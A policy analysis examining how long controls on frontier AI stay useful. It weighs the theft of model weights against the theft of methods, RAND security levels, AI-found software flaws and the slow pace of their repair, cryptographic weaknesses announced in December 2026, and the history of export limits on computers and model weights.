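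Whether a thief could profit by selling access to a stolen model is disputed. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would not make money from a public service, because it has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows for an exception if the stolen model offered exceptional performance for its price and its developer had not released it. Banerjee has the better argument about cost, because even if copying the weights is almost free, the thief would have to pay for the computing needed to answer each customer's questions. A competitor that already owned large data centres could still undercut the developer, because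 it would have no training costs to recover.

A party with many chips also has less need for the copy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that a smaller model can imitate a larger one, within limits, if its user uses more compute on each answer. The state could let a published model reason for longer or try many solutions, and so recover some of the ability it would otherwise have to steal. The criminal group cannot do this on one server. The copy is therefore hardest to replace for parties with few chips, although parties with many chips can do more with it.

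### Why guard weights that age quickly

A stolen model is worth most on the day its developer finishes training it. If an open-weight equivalent appears seven months later, a thief who takes the weights in the first week is ahead of the public for almost seven months, while one who takes them after five months is ahead for two. A rival that could steal every new model would stay level with the leader without paying for any final training runs. Protection therefore has to begin before release, and companies should not relax it for a new model just because the previous one has lost its value.

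The model most worth stealing may be one that the developer never plans to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, argues that companies should start by protecting the models they use internally. It lists versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions with extra training on dangerous subjects. These have abilities that a criminal would want, and the criminal would not have to remove the safeguards.

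Experiments on published models have found that removing safeguards from an ordinary copy takes little work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that legitimate developers have to use a model safely. This is a strong argument for preferring paid access over an uncontrolled copy. But it also applies to a retrained model, because a rival that trains its own can leave out safeguards from the start. Theft changes how soon someone has the model's abilities without the restrictions.

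A leak is also permanent, and even a thief who promised to delete the weights could hardly prove they had done so. RAND counted one or possibly two leaks of models that were among the best of their day, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As a leaked model ages, it does less to put a rival ahead, but it remains just as able to carry out a particular attack.

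The case for guarding weights is strongest for a model that can do AI research. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes the danger. If China stole such a model just as AI began to automate its own development, it could immediately use copies to improve AI, even if its own research had been far behind. Suppose the copies doubled the pace of China's progress, so that the compute it needed for a given capability fell 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. China could then close a tenfold compute gap in about eight months instead of 15. The stolen model would help China match models developed after the theft more quickly, which no earlier kind of model could do to the same extent.

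The number of chips limits this too. The state in the example could run about 400 copies, each working on several tasks at once, while the leader could run about 4,000 and would be speeding up as well. The criminal group would gain almost nothing, since it has no chips left to test the ideas its copy produced. Aschenbrenner accepts that the United States might still finish ahead after a theft, but argues that a lead of one or two months would leave no time for safety work, whereas a lead of one or two years might allow for it.

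### Whether methods are worth more than weights

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought protecting the methods for building models was more urgent than protecting weights, because companies were already developing the methods for far more powerful future models. He expected these "algorithmic secrets" to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute to a country that obtained them. He argued that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to build it would not have helped China much, and that guarding weights would become vital only a few years later, once those more powerful models existed.

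That range follows from an assumption about how far ahead American companies were. Aschenbrenner put the gain from better algorithms at half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, with further gains from post-training and tools. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. A six-month lead would give only a 1.8-fold advantage, or 3.2-fold if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. Chinese developers with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute were six to eight months behind in early 2026, so unless distillation closed much of the gap, their methods can hardly have been years behind.

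Aschenbrenner also predicted that the gap between closed and open models would grow much wider once companies stopped publishing their methods, unless those methods leaked. The gap stayed at a few months. Leaks would explain that, but so would distillation and independent discovery, so the small gap does not show that stolen methods were as valuable as he expected.

RAND returned to the question in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, in which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues agree that some methods are more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen the method before publication would not have gained a model to use, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. They add that a training recipe is useful only to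 someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, which weakens the argument for most thieves. A thief without those could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

A stolen method that cuts the compute needed threefold is worth 20,000 extra chips to the state, 2,000 to the firm and 16 to the criminal group. Stolen weights give all three thieves the result of a run on 100,000 chips. If the compute the state needs is otherwise falling sixfold a year, the method would let it match a given model about five months sooner, and would do the same for later models. A few such methods could easily be worth more to the state than one copy of the weights, but they would be worth almost nothing to the criminal group.

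Methods also age: they keep working, but they stop being an advantage once competitors discover them or someone publishes them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some lose their exclusive value within weeks, while others may keep it for years. Outsiders can also notice some methods without stealing anything. Anyone using a product whose model reasoned at length before answering could see the idea, but a subtle change to training may leave no visible trace.

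Even where methods are worth more than weights, protecting them may be a worse use of a security budget, because methods leak more easily than a large file and many engineers need them to do their jobs. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. Their report's strictest protections include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on working in more than one secret area.

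Aschenbrenner was more optimistic. He argued that only dozens of people need the full details of a given breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But they do not usually have to defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service that treats their secrets as a national priority.

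Companies can protect both their weights and their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their protections for methods on top of those for weights, partly because a thief can learn some of a developer's methods by studying its weights. Their example is a company that defends its weights at level 4 of RAND's scale and its methods at level 2. That would make sense for a developer worried mainly about criminals. One trying to keep a lead over a state with many chips has more reason to protect both at similar levels.

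### RAND's security levels and how far developers have got

The 2024 RAND study defines each level by the attackers it should stop and lists measures that experts thought necessary to reach it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
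| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, let fewer people use them and harden the software that staff and customers use to reach the model. It also called for programmes against insider threats, several layers of defence and realistic attacks by outside testers. Most of this was feasible within about a year. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it, would take more work, but the experts strongly supported it.

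Some of the stronger measures rely on the file's size. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a few hours over a fast connection, but it would take 144 days if hardware limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second. By then an open-weight equivalent might be only a month or two away, so the thief would have gained little. Such a limit does not protect methods, which can fit in a short message. RAND reports that experts disagreed sharply about the measure. Some thought developers could limit output without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought it would be both ineffective and severely disruptive. They were also divided over whether developers should cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens.

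Level 5 was not achievable in 2024, and RAND estimated that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. Every model that existed in 2024 will be obsolete by 2029. A developer that considered only the value of its current weights would therefore never invest in these measures, even though it will need them to protect whatever model it has when they are ready.

Progress since then has been limited. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. It found that Anthropic had adopted one level 4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. Anthropic had also begun to limit outgoing data, but through its network rather than the hardware that level 4 requires. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people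 familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3.

Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 did not involve weights. In March the company accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview and exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself on the day its limited release began. These incidents fit RAND's view that code and access are harder to contain than weights, which are stored in a few very large files. They are poor evidence that the weights are safe, because a competent intelligence service would try to hide a theft.

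Level 3 should stop the criminal group and the industrial spies a firm might hire, but not the state. Although the state has the shortest wait for an equivalent model, it can run the most copies and would gain the most from a model that does AI research. Anthropic has said it intends to be secure against theft by states by the time its models can dramatically accelerate AI progress. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that Anthropic was not on track to do this, and noted that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than level 4.

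Companies probably cannot reach security level 5 alone. RAND expected them to need help from national security agencies, and Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers have begun hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. Experienced staff can be in place within months, but isolated data centres and new security hardware take years to build.

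## Whether the time gained lets defenders prepare

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is useful if defenders can finish something in that time that reduces the harm. Whether the time gained is too short (premise 5 of the argument that controls expire) can therefore depend on the harm.

Defenders rarely get the whole useful life of a control, T, because it starts when the developer trains the model and they don't yet know what the model can do. If it takes them d months to find out and get the means to respond, and the work itself takes m months, they finish in time when

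d + m ≤ T

A developer that tests a model privately for four months before warning anyone has used up four months of T.

A lead of any size helps defenders only if they can use the better model themselves and act on what it finds. The best closed models were far ahead of Kimi K3 at exploiting browser flaws, for example, but that gap doesn't show how many months a hospital has to replace old equipment.

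Some defences help before they are complete. Each software flaw that a programmer repairs is one fewer for attackers to use, so even a short delay helps. But a vaccine protects nobody until people receive it, so a delay that ends halfway through its development may achieve nothing. Postponing an attack has some value even when nobody prepares, but that benefit lasts only as long as the control, which also burdens legitimate users.

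### Adaptation periods

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies about the frontier, which can focus on the few largest training runs, from policies about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed capability becomes cheaper every year, so a government that wants to withhold it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that governments should prepare for such capabilities before they spread, rather than try to withhold them indefinitely.

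The buffer begins when people can forecast a capability clearly, which may be before any model has it. Toner therefore supports lengthening it with limited restrictions that delay the capability's spread and better tests that give earlier warning. Earlier warning reduces d, and d is negative if defenders start before the developer trains the model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by when they interrupt a harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt fail, through training or software that flags suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds, for instance by having false documents planted among the real ones. A government that cannot finish a defence in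 time may still be able to prepare a remedy, such as backup power for hospitals.

Governments and companies may also waste the time gained. Bernardi and colleagues note that institutions may lack the money or technical staff to act, different parts of society may understand the risk differently, and countries may fail to coordinate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. A control could make delay more likely if it makes the problem look solved.

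Warnings in 2026 came after defenders' time to prepare had started. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months". In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By then, more than four months had passed since Anthropic announced the model that prompted much of the concern. But Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already funding work in 2024 to harden infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks.

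Wasted time weakens the case for a control but does not necessarily defeat it. Defenders who ignore an eight-month warning would not have prepared better without one, unless only a real attack would make them act. The burden a control imposes matters more than whether defenders waste some of the time it gains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. A control that imposes little burden can be worthwhile even if defenders use only part of the delay, but one as demanding as nonproliferation needs better evidence that they will use the time.

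### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described it as a leap in hacking ability and withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

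The value of this head start depends on how far the model was ahead of what attackers already had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner does not want.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit-writing ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on it (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

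The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

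Defenders benefit because they mostly need to find flaws, which they could already do with older models, while the control kept the large improvement in exploit writing from attackers. Organisations outside Project Glasswing could therefore have started work in April too, although they would have needed more staff time to discard false alarms.

The partners had the new model to themselves for only two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The US order of June 2026 then led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone, including defenders, for about three weeks. By December open-weight models had caught up with Fable 5 on overall benchmark scores. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was ahead of every closed model publicly released before September.

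Defenders with early access therefore had seven to eight months before anyone could download a model of similar general ability. The delay may be longer for exploit writing, because open-weight models have been further behind on that skill than on average.

Developers have since made similar arrangements for newer models. In September OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If this becomes normal practice, some defenders will get a head start with every new model, but it will be useful only if they can fix the flaws they find before the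 next model finds more.

### How fast people repair the flaws

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it listed 37,966 findings, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

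The count of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws. Some maintainers had apparently fixed the flaw without answering the report, so the ledger did not mark it as fixed. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which gives the company a reason to present the results dramatically.

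Even the higher figure is only about an eighth of the reported flaws after nearly seven months. At that pace, fixing the other 4,458 would take about four more years, or nearly 12 at the pace implied by VulnCheck's count. Repairs may speed up, since many reports were only weeks old in November, but new reports keep arriving.

There are fewer dangerous flaws than reports. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and have yet to assess nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. False and exaggerated reports take time that maintainers need for the serious ones. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report.

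VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger is as great as the company suggested. The low number is reassuring, but defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, and few attackers had a comparable model at the time.

Repair goes much faster when one organisation owns the software and can order the work. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That is almost 30 times the number of repairs in 680 open-source projects. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an internal issue may be as simple as a wrong setting. But the difference fits the view of experts Todd cites that repair is now the bottleneck.

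Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. Under such policies, the finder may usually publish the details when the period ends, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but those who are already behind could miss it. Users also have to install each fix, and attackers can now use AI to turn a published fix into an attack before users install it.

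### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In cryptography, defenders have to replace one method in many systems rather than repair thousands of unrelated mistakes. Computers set up private connections using mathematical problems thought to be too hard to solve quickly. Most of the internet uses two older families of these problems, RSA and elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements based on different mathematics, called post-quantum standards because they are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

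On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

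Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting users at risk. Publishing the December methods would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders still had years of work to do.

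The two companies are guarding a discovery as well as the models that made it, and a discovery is harder to keep secret than weights. They reached their results separately, so a third developer with a comparable model could probably do the same. The announcements also provide clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the government's guidance singled out and inferred that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to be practical.

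If open-weight developers match the unreleased models as quickly as they have matched others, outsiders could have similar tools by the second half of 2027. This rough estimate is based on general benchmarks, and original mathematics may take longer to reproduce. On this estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish the switch just in time, but most other organisations would be too late, because US and British authorities had set a goal of the start of 2031, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026). NIST has since promised a faster timetable.

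For some data, the switch to new encryption standards will come too late whenever it happens. The National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*), and the new standards protect only messages sent after the switch. The attack must therefore stay out of reach for at least as long as the switch takes, plus the time that the last message sent under the old method has to stay secret. If the switch takes four years and that message must stay secret for ten more, the total is 14 years, which is longer than any weight control is likely to last against a capable state.

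Soghoian objects that secrecy leaves defenders unable to tell which systems to fix first. He expects a rushed change to cost more than a planned one and to put important systems out of action. Naming the algorithms would let organisations begin with the most exposed systems but would also show attackers where to look. Defenders lose less from secrecy here than they would with an ordinary software flaw, because they can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing which older method is weak. Soghoian's objection is strongest for organisations that can afford to replace only some of their systems.

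The replacements exist because cryptographers spent years preparing for a different danger. In July Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided it does not break the new methods too. The US had already tried to speed up the switch with an executive order in June, according to the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. If the same discovery had come before the new standards were ready, a delay of six to eight months would have been far too short to design and test them.

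Searching for weaknesses early also gives defenders more time to prepare, and Anthropic and OpenAI justify their tests on this basis. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that any research that continues require security clearances and give the agency a first look at the findings. These restrictions might keep new attacks secret for longer, but defenders will get less warning if developers elsewhere continue the work.

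### Why biology is harder

Once a programmer has repaired a software flaw, copying the repair to a billion computers costs almost nothing. A vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. AI may shorten the design stage, but does much less to speed up trials and manufacturing.

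An attacker who can choose among pathogens also has an advantage over a defender who must prepare for all of them. Toner's suggestions for biology would help against a pathogen that nobody had predicted. They include antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Toner disclaims expertise in the field and doesn't estimate how long these measures would take.

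The quickest measure on her list is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make materials harder for an attacker to get. It needs rules and suppliers to cooperate, but no medical breakthrough, so a determined government might finish it in a year or two. Even a partial stockpile helps, since each mask protects someone. When a control will last less than a year, these measures are a better use of the time than starting a vaccine that will not be ready.

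Toner thought the period for one biological danger had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Guarding the newest model's weights does not extend that period once older models with the same ability have spread. Developers could extend it by removing virology knowledge from the models they publish, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that this might also hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease.

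### Comparing the time needed with the time available

The delays below apply to people who wait for open-weight models. A rival frontier developer may need only weeks to catch up. The cyber delay is the time from April 2026 until open-weight models matched Fable 5 on overall scores. The other delays are estimates based on the recent lag of six to eight months.

| Harm | Defence | Time the defence needs | Delay available | Enough time? |
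|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that one company controls | Find and repair flaws | Weeks to months (estimate) | 7–8 months | Often |
| Attacks on open-source software | Maintainers repair reported flaws | About 4 more years at the 2026 pace (estimate) | 7–8 months | For about an eighth of reported flaws |
| Attacks on hospitals and water plants | Replace old equipment | Several years (estimate) | 7–8 months | No, but backup plans may be ready |
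| Attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own cryptography | Switch to post-quantum standards | Up to 7 months (announced plan) | 6–8 months (estimate) | Probably, but narrowly |
| Attacks on other organisations' cryptography | Switch to post-quantum standards | About 4 years (official goal) | 6–8 months (estimate) | No |
| Decoding of messages already collected | None for copies already taken | Not applicable | 6–8 months (estimate) | No |
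| A novice making a known pathogen | Screen DNA orders | 1–2 years (estimate) | 6–8 months (estimate) | Only if work began early |
| An outbreak of an engineered pathogen | Develop and distribute a vaccine | 1 year or more after the outbreak (estimate) | 6–8 months (estimate) | No |

Where defenders have too little time to prepare, speeding up their work is usually more realistic than lengthening the delay. Maintainers would have to work about seven times as fast to fix the reported open-source flaws in another seven months, which might be possible with more money and better-checked reports. A control would give them four years only if the rival had no more than about 1/390,000 of the leader's compute, assuming the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year and the rival's own compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Even then, they would have less time if a better-equipped developer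 published an equivalent model first.

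## How rules on computers and model weights have aged

Between 1991 and 2002 the United States raised its export limit on high-performance computers almost a thousandfold, because ordinary machines kept reaching the old limits. In January 2025 it issued its only general licensing rule for model weights, which included ways to drop controls on older models. The government never enforced that rule, so its text shows how officials planned for models to age but not how well the plan would have worked.

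### The computer limits of the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers made this impossible, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling early models such as the IBM PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how officials then had to separate mass-market machines from supercomputers. An agreement with Japan, the main foreign producer, at first covered a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold.

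The number was a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It was a maximum calculated from the machine's design, not a speed measured on real work. A numerical limit covered new computers automatically, but unless someone raised it, it would eventually cover machines that anyone could buy. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed limits as obsolete and suggested indexing them.

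*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes most of the increases that followed.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
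| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four groups. The third, Tier 3, contained about 50 states where officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The limit for civilian buyers there rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the 1996 limit for Chinese civilian buyers.

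Goodman and colleagues set out a method for choosing the limit, which made sense only if it fell between two bounds. The lower bound was the performance of machines that were too small, numerous and widely sold to control. The upper bound was the performance needed for the least demanding important military work that required more than the lower bound.

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational tasks, such as defending ships against missiles, required at least about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, a control could protect the first group of tasks for at most about two years and the second for less than five. They recommended reviewing the limit at least every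 12 months.

In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but it was much harder to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that would be severely held back without a computer whose export could be controlled.

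### Foreign availability and linked machines

American companies dominated world sales of high-performance computers but had some foreign competitors. They argued that strict export limits would send customers to those competitors without keeping the technology from anyone. By 2000 the government was basing its limits on what manufacturers expected to sell in the next six months. *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, gives an example. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so President Clinton set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

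This kept the limit above the mass market, but the limit was not based on what a weapons designer could do with the machines. The 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Clinton's report to Congress covered only 22 of them and did not assess how any would affect national security if other countries could run it. When President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the justification again focused on availability.

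Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster that shared the work. Each machine was below the limit, so none needed a licence. By May 1999 people had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set the following year. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

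Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that they were harder to operate than to build, because people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand without a manufacturer's software. A country that had to use a cluster lost time and needed more skilled staff. Goodman and colleagues counted such delays and costs as a benefit of export controls, even when a determined buyer eventually got the computing power.

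MTOPS itself became a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. In 1997 a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, approved a new measure, weighted teraflops, in December 2005. The United States had adopted it by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The new measure still rated a computer by its theoretical peak speed.

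### The licensing rule for model weights

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule combined limits on chip exports with a new control on model weights, listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. It also covered models that foreign companies trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export law. Applications faced a presumption of denial unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries.

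Companies based in the listed countries could receive weights without a licence. They could also store the weights in most other places if the site met security requirements, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule did not newly restrict selling access to a model through an app or a programming interface, so foreign customers could still buy its outputs.

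The bureau exempted open-weight models. None was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the best were weaker than the best closed models. The bureau also judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It mentioned small research groups that use open models to study safety, and small companies that had built leading translation tools on them.

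In its case for controlling the most advanced closed models, the bureau reasoned that a rival who had worked out a model's design and code still could not use it without the weights, and could not train new weights without "thousands of advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). It was already restricting chip exports, and the same rule tightened those restrictions. The bureau adopted the presumption of denial because a single leak might give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

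The bureau did not control models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because controls on them "would be ineffective". Their weights were already stored around the world, and foreign sources offered such models. The same foreign-availability test had led to higher limits on computers, but this time the bureau applied it when first setting the threshold.

The claim about thousands of chips was reasonable in January 2025 but would age quickly. At the per-chip speed of xAI's Grok 4 run, 10²⁶ operations take about 23,000 H100 chips three months. If the compute needed for the same capability halves each year, the number of chips a rival needs for a three-month run stays above 1,000 for four and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, the upper estimate for a rival using published methods and public data, the number drops below 1,000 after 21 months. If it falls fifteenfold a year, the rate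 for a rival that can also train on a stronger model's outputs, that happens after 14 months, which would have been March 2026.

### How the rule allowed for ageing

The bureau wrote in its explanation of the rule that it would not require licences for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". It reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker model when a better one was free to download. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese company could end the control on an American model by publishing a better open-weight model.

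The regulation itself, in Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, compares training operations instead of power. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model is exempt if its developer used fewer than N operations. Since the control begins at 10²⁶, the threshold in practice is

the larger of 10²⁶ and N

The note adds that N should not fall when algorithms improve, so that exporters have certainty. It measures capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to do it.

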